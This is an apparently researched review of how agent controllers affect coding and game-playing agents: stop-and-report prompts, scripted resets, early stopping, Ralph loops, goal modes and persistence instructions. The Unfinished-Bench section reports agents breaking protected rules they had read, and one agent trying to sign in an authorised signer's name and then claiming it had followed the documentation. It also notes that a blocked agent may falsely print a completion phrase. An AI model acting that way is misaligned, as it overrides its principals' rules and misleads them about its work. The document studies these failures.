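Refactoring a program and adding a feature both mean editing code that already works. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, tracked the damage from such edits over 60 successive change requests to one web service. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the requests in two Java frameworks, Spring and OfficeFloor, with ten runs for each combination of framework and instruction. Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, a conflict of interest that matters more when comparing the frameworks than when comparing instructions.

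One instruction asked for well-structured code. In another condition, the script graded each change and sent the agent back for one round of refactoring if the grade was poor, much as a scripted controller would. In every condition, the agent got at least 98 percent of the new rules right when it added them over the last twelve requests, but it had trouble with the older rules. Under the plain instruction, 6 of the 20 runs never passed the full set of accumulated tests during those requests. That number rose to 14 with the request for good structure and to 12 with the graded refactoring. The request for structure also raised the cost of a run by 23 percent in Spring and 17 percent in OfficeFloor.

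The graded refactoring had mixed results. In Spring, the share of the last twelve requests after which everything worked rose from 27 to 31 percent, while in OfficeFloor it fell from 33 to 17 percent. These averages are unstable because there were only ten runs per condition and most runs passed either nearly everything or almost nothing. Still, asking for better structure did not keep old behaviour from breaking, and in most comparisons more of it broke.

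One likely reason is that agents refactor without checking the result. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compared a basic refactoring prompt with one that had the agent consult a code-quality score as it worked. In the logs it examined, one agent tried to run its refactored program on a sample input, and the other sessions ended without the agent compiling or running anything.

Repeating the request to refactor brings little further benefit. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave agents 60 small Java programs that were already clean and asked them ten times in a row to refactor further. Most of the improvement in quality came in the first round. After that, the agents kept adding code and making the parts of the program more dependent on each other. They left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smallest programs, GPT-5.5 split out new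 functions or classes about 27 times as often as it merged them back. GPT-5.4 added and later deleted an average of 13 elements per program.

This result is relevant to Rodionov's schedule, which sends three rounds of simplification prompts at nearly every return without testing whether the first was enough. The comparison is imperfect because an agent in a game usually has new evidence to work into its program between returns, while the agents working on the Java programs had no new reason to change anything. But the game agent gets no new evidence during the three rounds of a single return either, and no experiment has compared three rounds with one.

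### Does cleaner code pay off later?

People usually defend refactoring by saying that it helps later, when the code has to change again. SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al.) tests this directly, because each checkpoint builds on the last. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint (-0.02) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (-0.21 and 0.50). These correlations do not establish causation, since harder problems lead to both longer code and more failures. But they suggest that a prompt asking for shorter code might help more than one asking the agent to split up large functions.

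If refactoring helps, it may reduce token use before it improves correctness. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared how agents worked on cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories and found that the structure of the code affects how agents reread it, and therefore how many tokens they use. That result comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one harness.

Chapados and colleagues expect clean structure to matter more as codebases grow to millions of lines, far larger than the programs in these benchmarks. They propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests to compare the cost and correctness of later changes to code written with and without feedback. Sagenschneider's 60 requests are a step toward such a benchmark, but over those requests the benefits of better structure had not yet outweighed its cost.

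## Does it matter who decides when to stop and restart?

A controller can change when a turn ends or who starts a new attempt without changing how the agent works on the task. In Rodionov's October study, such changes raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1 to 11 points. They also raised costs, tripling them in one setting.

### One changed instruction

Rodionov built two agents with the same code, tools and controller. They differ in one instruction, which appears in the opening message and every continuation prompt. The plain agent is told, "Continue working until you have completed your task." The stop-and-report agent is told to work "as long as you can proceed confidently", and to stop and report back before acting again if it meets a problem, an ambiguity or anything else that makes it unsure.

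The instruction asks the agent to report to "me", which suggests a person, but the report goes only to the script, which doesn't read it. The script answers every report with the same reminder to keep working toward the goal in the environment description and reread that description if necessary. The agent then continues in the same conversation, with the same files and no new information. The plain agent would get the same reminder if it returned early, but its instruction gives it less reason to return.

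Suppose an agent in AGI Maze steps onto a river, and the current carries it two cells downstream. The plain agent might keep moving and try to work out where it is. The stop-and-report agent might report that its position no longer matches its map. The reminder doesn't mention rivers, but it prompts the agent to reread the description, which explains them.

Rodionov ran both agents with GPT-5.5 at high and xhigh effort and with GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh and max effort. The agents played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and 106 mazes and attempted the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, normally three times in each setting. This is a clear improvement on the July study, which had only one run per game. Codex's own web search was off, but agents could still reach another search tool. Rodionov found attempts to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs and dropped every affected repetition in full, so five of this study's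 averages rest on two repetitions.

Rodionov chose the wording of the stop-and-report instruction through experiments on ARC-AGI-3, so part of the gain there could come from picking a version that happened to do well. AGI Maze is a cleaner test because Rodionov did not use its scores to choose the instruction.

### Gains in the games, little change at the terminal

Each cell in the table shows the change from the plain agent to the stop-and-report agent. The first pair of numbers is the average score, and the pair in brackets is the number of cost tokens for the whole benchmark, in millions.

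| Model and effort | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | AGI Maze after tutorials | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 → 34.86 (9.4 → 14.2) | 50.89 → 51.57 (14.1 → 17.3) | 46.72 → 49.21 (21.7 → 28.0) | 79.40 → 80.34 (5.8 → 5.9) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.45 → 52.36 (16.1 → 20.2) | 63.32 → 66.69 (18.8 → 22.7) | 58.35 → 58.15 (29.3 → 37.3) | 82.77 → 83.71 (7.4 → 6.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.81 → 77.33 (16.3 → 16.6) | 60.35 → 63.26 (8.6 → 9.1) | 62.62 → 65.69 (21.8 → 30.2) | 84.27 → 86.52 (5.6 → 5.6) |
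| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.59 → 90.96 (15.3 → 18.0) | 69.35 → 71.87 (8.3 → 10.8) | 68.03 → 73.26 (28.0 → 39.0) | 86.89 → 85.39 (6.4 → 6.6) |

On ARC-AGI-3, the stop-and-report agent scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher than the plain agent and cost 2 to 52 percent more. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.5 at high effort, where the stop-and-report agent's worst run beat the plain agent's best. At xhigh effort, the gain of 1.9 points comes from a single run that scored 58.48. The other two runs scored 49.48 and 49.13, slightly below the plain agent's average. The average gain over all four settings is 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 based on the spread between repetitions. The instruction probably helped on these 25 games, but the size of the benefit in any one setting is uncertain.

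In AGI Maze, the stop-and-report agent scored higher in seven of eight comparisons and cost 7 to 40 percent more. Its average gain across all eight was 2.5 points. It lost the other comparison by 0.20 points, which is effectively a tie. That loss would have been a small gain if Rodionov had kept the repetition with a search attempt. It also depends on the scoring formula, which Rodionov chose after seeing the data. If full marks required finishing within 60 percent of the reference number of moves instead of 70, the stop-and-report agent would be ahead, while at 80 percent it would still be behind.

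The changes on Terminal-Bench ranged from -1.50 to +2.25 points, a difference of one or two tasks out of 89. With GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, the plain agent's results varied by seven tasks between repetitions. Costs hardly rose, and with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort they fell by 15 percent, which suggests that the agent seldom stopped to report. Rodionov doesn't report the number of stops on any benchmark, so we can't tell how much each agent's behaviour changed.

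### A specialised agent that adds procedures

The stop-and-report agent still trailed an agent built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, by 15 to 19 points in three settings and by 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort. The specialised agent is an updated version of the text-only variant from the July study. It averaged 92.24 with GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, almost the same as the 92.34 that a nearly identical version scored in July.

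The specialised agent's advantage comes with prescribed procedures. Its client files every observation by level and attempt, whereas the general agents get one long sequence of numbered steps. To compare two failed attempts at level 3, the specialised agent can open the records of those attempts, while a general agent first has to work out which steps belong to them. As in the July version, the specialised agent must also keep written notes, including a model of the game, and its controller handles RESET and prompts it to analyse each failure.

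None of this tells the agent how a particular game works. The general agents' environment description covers levels, attempts and resets, and says that later levels often extend earlier rules. Their main prompt lets them reorganise the records and write any files they like. A general agent could therefore set up the same filing system and keep the same notes, but it isn't required to.

Rodionov describes this as a qualitative judgement, and it holds for rules and solutions. It is slightly less accurate for hints, because the specialised agent's level-1 prompt calls the game a simple visual puzzle whose solution may become clear after a few moves. This hint is useful because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the first level of each game as an intentionally easy tutorial. The general agents are told that the game is a visual puzzle, but not that it starts out simple.

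### Giving RESET to the script

The specialised agent differs from the general ones in so many ways that we can't tell from the gap between them which procedure matters. Rodionov therefore took the stop-and-report agent and changed only how it handles RESET.

The environment description already told the agent to use RESET after GAME_OVER and to avoid it otherwise. In the new version, a prompt forbids the agent from sending RESET and asks it to report when the game is lost. The script then sends RESET and resumes the conversation with the usual reminder, a notice that the level has restarted, and the new screen. It does not ask the agent to analyze the failure.

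The table compares this scripted version with the stop-and-report agent and the specialised agent, again with millions of cost tokens in brackets. The last column shows the scripted version's gain over stop-and-report as a percentage of the specialised agent's gain over stop-and-report. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, that is (45.92 - 34.86)/(53.19 - 34.86), or 60 percent.

| Model and effort | Stop-and-report | Scripted RESET | Specialised agent | Share of gap recovered |
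|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.86 (14.2) | 45.92 (42.2) | 53.19 (64.1) | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 52.36 (20.2) | 61.44 (45.5) | 71.11 (63.6) | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 77.33 (16.6) | 84.59 (18.4) | 92.24 (27.0) | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 90.96 (18.0) | 93.31 (18.9) | 97.85 (26.3) | 34% |

The average gain is 7.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so this effect is better established than that of the stop-and-report instruction. The individual shares are less precise. The 34 percent share is based on a difference of 2.35 points, and in that setting two of the three stop-and-report runs scored higher than the lowest run with scripted RESET.

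With GPT-5.5 at high effort, scripted RESET tripled token use, from 14.2 to 42.2 million cost tokens. At xhigh effort, token use more than doubled. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose by only 11 and 5 percent at those settings. The published tables contain only totals, so they do not show where the extra tokens went. With GPT-5.5, the plain agent at xhigh effort scored 50.45 using 16.1 million cost tokens, so raising the effort setting gave a higher score with fewer cost tokens than adding scripted RESET at high effort.

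The experiment changes slightly more than who sends the RESET command. An agent that controls its own resets can lose a level, send RESET and try again within the same turn. Under the scripted version, it has to report the loss and end its turn, and it starts the next attempt with a fresh reminder of the goal. The benefit could come from more disciplined resets or from this forced break after every loss. Either way, the rule was one the agent already had, and it worked better when the script carried it out.

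### Stopping and restarting in ordinary software

Without a signal like GAME_OVER, a controller for coding tasks has to use weaker evidence to decide when to stop and when to start over.

Coding agents that decide for themselves when to stop often stop late. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when agents first produced a correct patch on three benchmarks. In its core settings, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps in a solved run came after that point. The agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, and their later edits sometimes broke the fix.

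An outside rule can cut some of this work. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and tested the patch as it stood after each command. A rule that only ends a run doesn't change the steps before it, so they could calculate which patch each run would have submitted, and how much it would have saved, without rerunning the agents. One of their rules stops the run once the same patch has passed the agent's own tests twice. In a replication on 386 new runs, this rule saved 23 percent of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage points, though the test could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

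Whether such a rule does harm depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues write the change in the share of solved tasks as

$$\Delta Q = -r \cdot u \cdot \delta$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and $\delta$ is the share of such changes that repair a patch minus the share that break one. Suppose a rule stops 60 percent of runs, the agent would have changed its patch in 40 percent of them, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The rule then loses 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2.4 points. If the agent would have changed only 10 percent of the patches, the loss is 0.6 points.

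This explains why the same rule had different effects in different harnesses. With Qwen3.6-27B, it lowered the score by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, where the agent later changed its patch in 10 percent of the stopped runs, and by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, where the agent did so in 40 percent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

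Restarting is harder to judge than stopping because it also depends on how the next attempt would go. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, point out that a restart helps only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed with the remaining budget than the current one. A script can therefore spot failing runs well and still reduce the number of successes. For example, if 50 of 100 runs would fail, a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time might flag 45 of those and 5 that would succeed. If the script restarts all 50 flagged runs and no fresh attempt succeeds, it loses 5 successes. If 80 percent of the fresh attempts succeed, it gets 40 successes in place of those 5, a net gain of 35.

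In their own experiments on 19 SWE-bench Verified issues, an apparent gain of 2.29 points from restarting came from a single failed run. With a second model, restarting lowered success by 42.29 points. These restarts erased the agent's work, whereas an agent in Rodionov's games keeps its notes and conversation, so the results do not apply directly to those games.

The timing of a restart also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared restart policies offline on 47 recorded runs. Restarting only 30 of the runs, at about step 7 on average, raised expected success from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting every run at its point of no return, around step 43, raised it to 53 percent. The early policy relied on measured success rates that a live controller would not normally have, but the comparison suggests that a script that always waits for GAME_OVER loses some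 of the benefit of restarting.

### Practice that lowered scores

Rodionov also tested whether more experience helps. The agents played each of the 106 target mazes both on its own and after seven tutorial mazes in the same run. A tutorial shows the complete map, including the walls, keys and treasure, and the player's current position. In the target maze, the agent sees only the outer boundary and its starting position. Only the target counts toward the score, but the cost includes the tutorials.

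Tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores. The plain agent lost 4.2 points at high effort and 5.0 at xhigh, while the stop-and-report agent lost 2.4 and 8.5. In three of these four comparisons, every repetition with tutorials scored below every repetition without them, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, tutorials raised both agents' scores by a little over 2 points at xhigh effort. At max effort, the plain agent lost 1.3 points and the stop-and-report agent gained 1.4. Total cost was 1.5 to 3.6 times as high with tutorials as without them.

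The GPT-5.5 agents did worse with relevant experience in the conversation than without it, and Rodionov does not identify the cause. The agents may have picked up habits that suit an open map, where the task is to plan a route, and applied them to mazes that they had to explore. The long record of earlier mazes may also have distracted them.

### Better use of information, or more computation?

One of Rodionov's two explanations for the gains is that the controller helps the agent use what it already has. This fits the RESET experiment well, since the agent knew the rule from the start. It also fits the specialised agent, which must keep notes that a general agent could have kept on its own. The tutorials support the idea behind this explanation, because they show that having useful material does not guarantee using it well.

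Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence of this kind of failure in *Knowing When to Stop*. They put faults into the environment of otherwise solvable repair tasks, for example by making the source folder read-only. In 98.6 percent of runs that needed outside help, the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help, after seven or eight steps on average. About a third still continued to the 80-step limit.

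Chen and colleagues then added a script for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that rarely asked for help. When the errors in the conversation matched a known pattern, the script reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a help request with those errors already filled in. The share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. The agent could finish the task once a request had led to a repaired environment, and the success rate rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. The success rate hardly changed on tasks without a fault.

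So a reminder made of old information can change what a coding agent does. But agents in that experiment got real help when they asked for it, while Rodionov's script offers none. Stopping too soon also does less harm under Rodionov's script, which sends the agent back to work, so an unnecessary report wastes at most one turn. When Chen and colleagues first gave agents a tool for handing off a task, ten runs ended with an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared by itself, and all ten failed.

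Rodionov's other explanation is that the controller makes the agent compute more, or at more useful moments. Writing a report and resuming afterward both take reasoning, and both happen just when the agent is unsure. This explanation fits the link between higher average scores and higher average costs on ARC-AGI-3. It also fits the stop-and-report runs with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, where the one strong run used 27.0 million cost tokens and the two weaker runs used about 17 million each, close to the plain agent's average.

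However, the total amount of computation can't fully explain the gains. With GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, the stop-and-report instruction added 6.5 points for 2 percent more cost, and scripted RESET added another 7.3 points for 11 percent more. Even if these gains are partly luck, the extra spending looks too small to account for them. Computation could still have helped by being used at better moments, which the total doesn't measure.

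Better runs also cost more in some cases and less in others. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the best run of each general agent was its most expensive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the plain agent's best run was its cheapest at both effort settings, perhaps because less work went into failed attempts.

The two explanations also overlap. If an agent rereads the description after a reminder and notices a rule it had missed, it has both made better use of the available information and used more tokens when they were helpful. Rodionov did not run the agents at matched cost or report what they did after each reminder, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

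## What happens when the agent is told to keep going?

Rodionov's stop-and-report instruction lets an agent stop when it is unsure. Many controllers instead push the agent to continue until the task is finished. This can help agents that would otherwise quit early, but it can also lead agents to break rules they have read, as happened in a large experiment with 12 models.

### From a shell loop to goal modes

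The shell loop of July 2025 is the work of Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Whenever Claude Code exits, the loop starts it again with the text of the same file. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), the technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025.

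Each pass begins with an empty conversation, so the prompt has to direct the agent to files that record the state of the project. As Huntley (2025) explains in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the agent reads the specifications and a prioritised to-do list and picks the most important item. It implements that item, runs the relevant tests, updates the list and commits the change. It also has to write down why each test exists, because the agent in the next pass won't have seen the reasoning.

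Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language and is open about the loop's failures. Sometimes the agent searches the code, wrongly concludes that a feature is missing and builds it again. Some mornings the code no longer compiles, and a person has to decide whether to throw the changes away or write new prompts to rescue them. Huntley deleted the to-do list several times and had the agent write a new one.

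A hook can similarly keep the agent working from inside the harness. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at set points. A Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding, and if it blocks the stop, the agent keeps working. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, uses such a hook to resend the same prompt until the agent prints a preset phrase or reaches a limit on the number of repeats. The files persist between repeats, as in Huntley's version, but the agent stays in the same session instead of starting a new one.

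Goal modes replace the agreed phrase with a condition. A Claude Code user might type `/goal` and then require that all tests in a certain folder pass. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small separate model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts. "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work with the evaluator's reason as guidance, while "met" and "impossible" both end the goal. Codex also has a `/goal` command, but according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, the agent stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition.

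Claude Code's version is less of a fixed script than Rodionov's controllers, because the evaluator gives a new reason after every turn. The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it judges from what the agent has shown in the conversation. A Stop hook can be stricter because it can run the tests itself.

### Starting afresh or continuing

Huntley argues for starting each pass with an empty conversation because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about 170,000 tokens in this case, and results get worse as this context window fills up. However, the agent then uses tokens to reread the specifications on each pass and, as after a crash, keeps only the ideas that are in the files.

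Some evidence on this comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks ranging from software engineering to formal mathematics. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit their work to a separate judge for feedback along the way. On 17 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 in the best of six separate two-hour attempts. However, each separate attempt started without either the earlier files or the earlier conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how Huntley's loop would have done.

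Another test in *EdgeBench* separates the two better. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or one million tokens, and could keep files in both cases. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. So keeping more of the conversation in context helped this model even when it could save its progress in files. Huntley was writing about models from 2025, which may have performed worse in long conversations.

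### Three kinds of persistence under one time limit

An appendix to *EdgeBench* compares the methods directly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each worked on 14 tasks under three conditions, with 12 hours per run and normally three runs per task:

- In the base condition, the agent works in one continuing session. A hook prevents it from leaving voluntarily, and the harness resumes the session after an abnormal exit.
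- In goal mode, the agent sets itself a goal at the start, keeps it active, and marks it complete only after validating the result.
- In the Ralph loop, each pass starts a new agent on the same files. The agent reads and updates a progress file, and the script adds the judge's feedback to that file before the next pass. A run can have up to 100 passes of at most two hours each.

The base condition already blocks early exit, so the experiment compares different ways of keeping the agent working. It does not show what happens when an agent can stop early. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight of the tasks and for all 14.

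| Task | GPT-5.5: base | Goal | Loop | GPT-5.4: base | Goal | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising storyboard | 77.0 | 88.3 | 97.3 | 65.7 | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| Borden source inversion | 38.5 | 32.8 | 62.2 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 23.2 |
| Battery anomalies | 30.2 | 23.8 | 48.8 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Compiler for a new language | 72.4 | 70.6 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 51.2 |
| Formal proof (flt-regular) | 75.1 | 66.7 | 58.6 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
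| Transport game (OpenTTD) | 28.1 | 39.8 | 30.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| PocketBase server features | 62.5 | 62.5 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| Symbolic integration | 44.0 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

With GPT-5.5, the three averages are within one point of each other. The largest gain is 5.7 points, for GPT-5.4 in goal mode, and it comes mostly from PocketBase and symbolic integration. The average gain on the other 12 tasks is 1.2 points. If the 14 tasks are treated as a sample, the four differences from the base have standard errors of 1.7 to 4.0 points, and none reaches two standard errors.

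The averages hide large differences on individual tasks. With GPT-5.5, the loop gained more than 15 points on three tasks and lost more than 15 on four. Some of these differences may be real, since the loop improved the storyboard and source-inversion tasks with both models. But the loop also put the judge's feedback in a file that every new agent had to read, so those gains could have come from better notes rather than the fresh start.

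Other differences may be due to a single run. On PocketBase, the loop lost 20.8 points with both models, but one failed run per model could explain both losses without a consistent weakness. The scores 20.8, 41.7 and 62.5 are exactly the averages you get if one, two or three of three runs score 62.5 and the rest score zero. Service problems also left some GPT-5.4 averages with fewer than three runs, including only one for the loop on symbolic integration.

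### Agents that submit too early

Preventing an agent from stopping early should matter more when its usual harness lets it stop. An early test of this came from PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine learning papers. Starace and colleagues found that most models ended their runs well before time ran out. They then built a version of the agent that could not end the task early and had to work in small steps. The score for o1 rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent and o3-mini's rose from 2.6 to 8.5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1. The prompt changed along with the exit rule, so either change could explain these shifts.

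Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *AUTOLAB*. Each of their 36 tasks gives the agent a working but poorly performing program and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. One task shows how much continued work can achieve when the agent can measure each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 cut a program's running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18 over about 40 minutes and 44 rounds of changes and measurements. On the same task, Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped.

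When Xu and colleagues tried the tasks in mini-swe-agent, a harness designed mainly for patching code, models tended to submit too early. They replaced the harness's system prompt with one that includes the instruction "DO NOT submit at first pass" and tells the agent to keep optimising until it has used a meaningful part of its budget or reached the target score.

Xu and colleagues give no scores for the old prompt, so the effect of the rewrite is unknown. They do compare mini-swe-agent with the rewritten prompt to their default harness, Terminus 2, on 25 tasks scored from 0 to 1. With mini-swe-agent, MiMo-V2.5 scored 0.20 higher and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.13 higher, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower. This is weak evidence for the prompt itself, because the two harnesses differ in more than how hard they push the agent to keep going.

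Telling every agent to continue would also be wrong for some models. In the default harness, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after little exploration, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Hunyuan 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time without submitting anything. The first two might benefit from being told to continue, but the other three needed to submit sooner. A controller can track time, so it could tell the agent to keep working early in the run and to submit near the end.

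### More persistence, more broken rules

In all these benchmarks, an agent that keeps going risks little more than wasted time or a worse solution. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office tasks that they can finish only by breaking a rule. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven simulated organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. Each scenario has a protected item that the agent must leave alone, such as a payment that lacks a signature or mailboxes under a legal hold. The agent can follow the rule by doing part of the job and reporting back. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, and the agent has no way to ask.

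In one version of each scenario, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task tells the agent to consult. In another, the user states the same rule in the instruction. Lee and colleagues ran both versions with and without persistence. Without it, the agent receives only the task, and the run ends when the agent stops. Persistence adds three things:

- The harness keeps its built-in instructions to work until the task is complete.
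- The user's message ends with a sentence that begins "See this through to completion".
- When the agent stops early, the harness sends a re-prompt, up to six times. It asks the agent to reread the request and "keep going until you have finished the requested task".

Each re-prompt opens with a line stating that the message is automated and does not come from the user, so that the agent doesn't take the re-prompt as the user's permission to ignore the rule. A program then checks the logs and the final state of the system to see whether the agent changed the protected item.

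The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation for four of the 12 open-weight models and for all 12 together. Each model had 194 tasks per rule position, made up of two variants of each scenario.

| Model | Rule in document: no persistence | Persistence | Rule from user: no persistence | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
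| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 32.2 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Telling the agent to keep going raised the violation rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. For rules in documents, the models fell into two very different groups. Six went from an average of 61 percent to 80 percent, and the other six from 3.4 percent to 7.1 percent. The choice of model therefore affected the rate far more than the instruction to keep going did, although the instruction roughly doubled the rate in the group with lower rates.

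The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations by agents told to keep going, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model judged a sample of transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 such cases, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. The agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised signer. When the tool rejected this, it stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second re-prompt, it noted that an exception was meant for payments that a bank had returned, but used it anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user had stated the same rule directly, the model followed it through six re-prompts.

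### Another turn, or the instruction to continue?

The agent in that example broke the rule after a re-prompt that both gave it another turn and told it to continue. To separate these two effects, Lee and colleagues ran a marker-only condition. They left out the opening instructions to finish, and whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent only the line identifying an automated notice.

The extra turns alone barely changed the violation rate. On the half of the tasks used for this test, agents violated document rules at an average rate of 31.8 percent without persistence and 33.0 percent with the marker alone. For rules from the user, the rates were 4.5 and 4.6 percent. Only one of the 24 combinations, gpt-oss-120b with document rules, showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about one at the 5 percent threshold.

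This is the kind of neutral-message control that Rodionov's refactoring experiment lacked, but it does not equalise the amount of work. The median run had 22 tool calls without persistence, 24 with the marker alone and 41 with full persistence. An agent that does nearly twice as much work has more opportunities to break a rule. The marker-only result shows that resuming the agent does little harm by itself, but it does not separate the harm caused by the pressure to finish from the harm caused by the additional work that follows.

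The re-prompts also account for only part of the effect. In 439 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence, and in half of those pairs it did so before any re-prompt arrived. That share varied by model. With document rules, it was 4 of 19 pairs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 13 of 20 for Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next. A developer who removes the re-prompts but leaves "don't stop until it's done" in the opening prompt may therefore still have much of the problem.

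The exact split is uncertain because each run happened only once. The published rates imply that in about 83 pairs the agent broke the rule only without persistence. If random variation is equal in both directions, a similar number of the 439 pairs are also due to chance rather than persistence, and more of these may be in the group that never received a re-prompt.

The reasons agents gave also point to the opening instruction. In the judged sample of 178 violations with persistence, agents cited the user's goal in 83 percent of cases, the completion sentence in the opening message in 42 percent, and a re-prompt in 37 percent. They mistook a re-prompt for permission in only 4 of the 91 judged violations where they had received one.

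These rates don't measure how often persistent agents break rules in ordinary work, because in every scenario with a rule, the agent must either break it or leave the task unfinished. Lee and colleagues also tested only one harness and no proprietary models. They ran some tasks with no rule, but never with persistence, so the benchmark measures the harm of persistence but not how much more legitimate work it gets done. The median run used 934,000 input tokens with persistence and 255,000 without.

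The danger also exists outside simulated offices. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an incident involving Hugging Face. Agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up, and when they could not solve a task, they increasingly used methods that were not permitted.

### Ends other than success

If a controller accepts only success, a blocked agent can either keep using up its budget or find a way to make the task look finished. Existing loops differ in which other endings they allow.

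| Loop | What counts as success | Other ways to end |
|---|---|---|
| Huntley's shell loop | No built-in test | A person interrupts it |
| Ralph Loop plugin | The agent prints the agreed phrase | The repeat limit, or the user cancels |
| Claude Code's goal mode | A second model judges the condition met | The second model judges it impossible, the agent stops using tools, an error needs a person, or the user clears the goal |
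| Codex's goal mode | The agent is confident that it has met the condition | The user pauses or clears the goal |

The Ralph Loop plugin recognises only one completion phrase, so the agent can't use a second phrase to report that it is blocked. A blocked agent has to continue until it reaches the repeat limit, unless it falsely prints the completion phrase. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict is better, but it still depends on the evaluator recognising that the agent is stuck. Anthropic also offers an experimental hook whose evaluator can check the work more thoroughly by opening files and running commands, but this hook has no "impossible" verdict.

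A developer could have the agent return a short status with its report, such as "done", "blocked" or "impossible", and have the script accept several endings:

- A rule or a missing permission prevents the rest of the work. The agent should name the obstacle and the person who could remove it.
- The task is impossible as stated, or it needs a decision that the user has not delegated. OpenAI gives an example of this in a goal for improving prompts, which tells the agent to stop if further changes would need product or policy guidance.
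- The time, money or number of turns has run out. The script should count these itself. In Claude Code, a user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal, but the evaluator judges this from the conversation, so it is not a hard limit.
- The agent keeps returning without doing anything. Claude Code overrides a Stop hook that has blocked the exit eight times in a row with no tool call in between, according to Anthropic.
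- An error will not go away by itself, such as a failed login or an exhausted credit balance. Anthropic has Claude Code clear the goal in these cases but keep it active after temporary failures such as rate limits.

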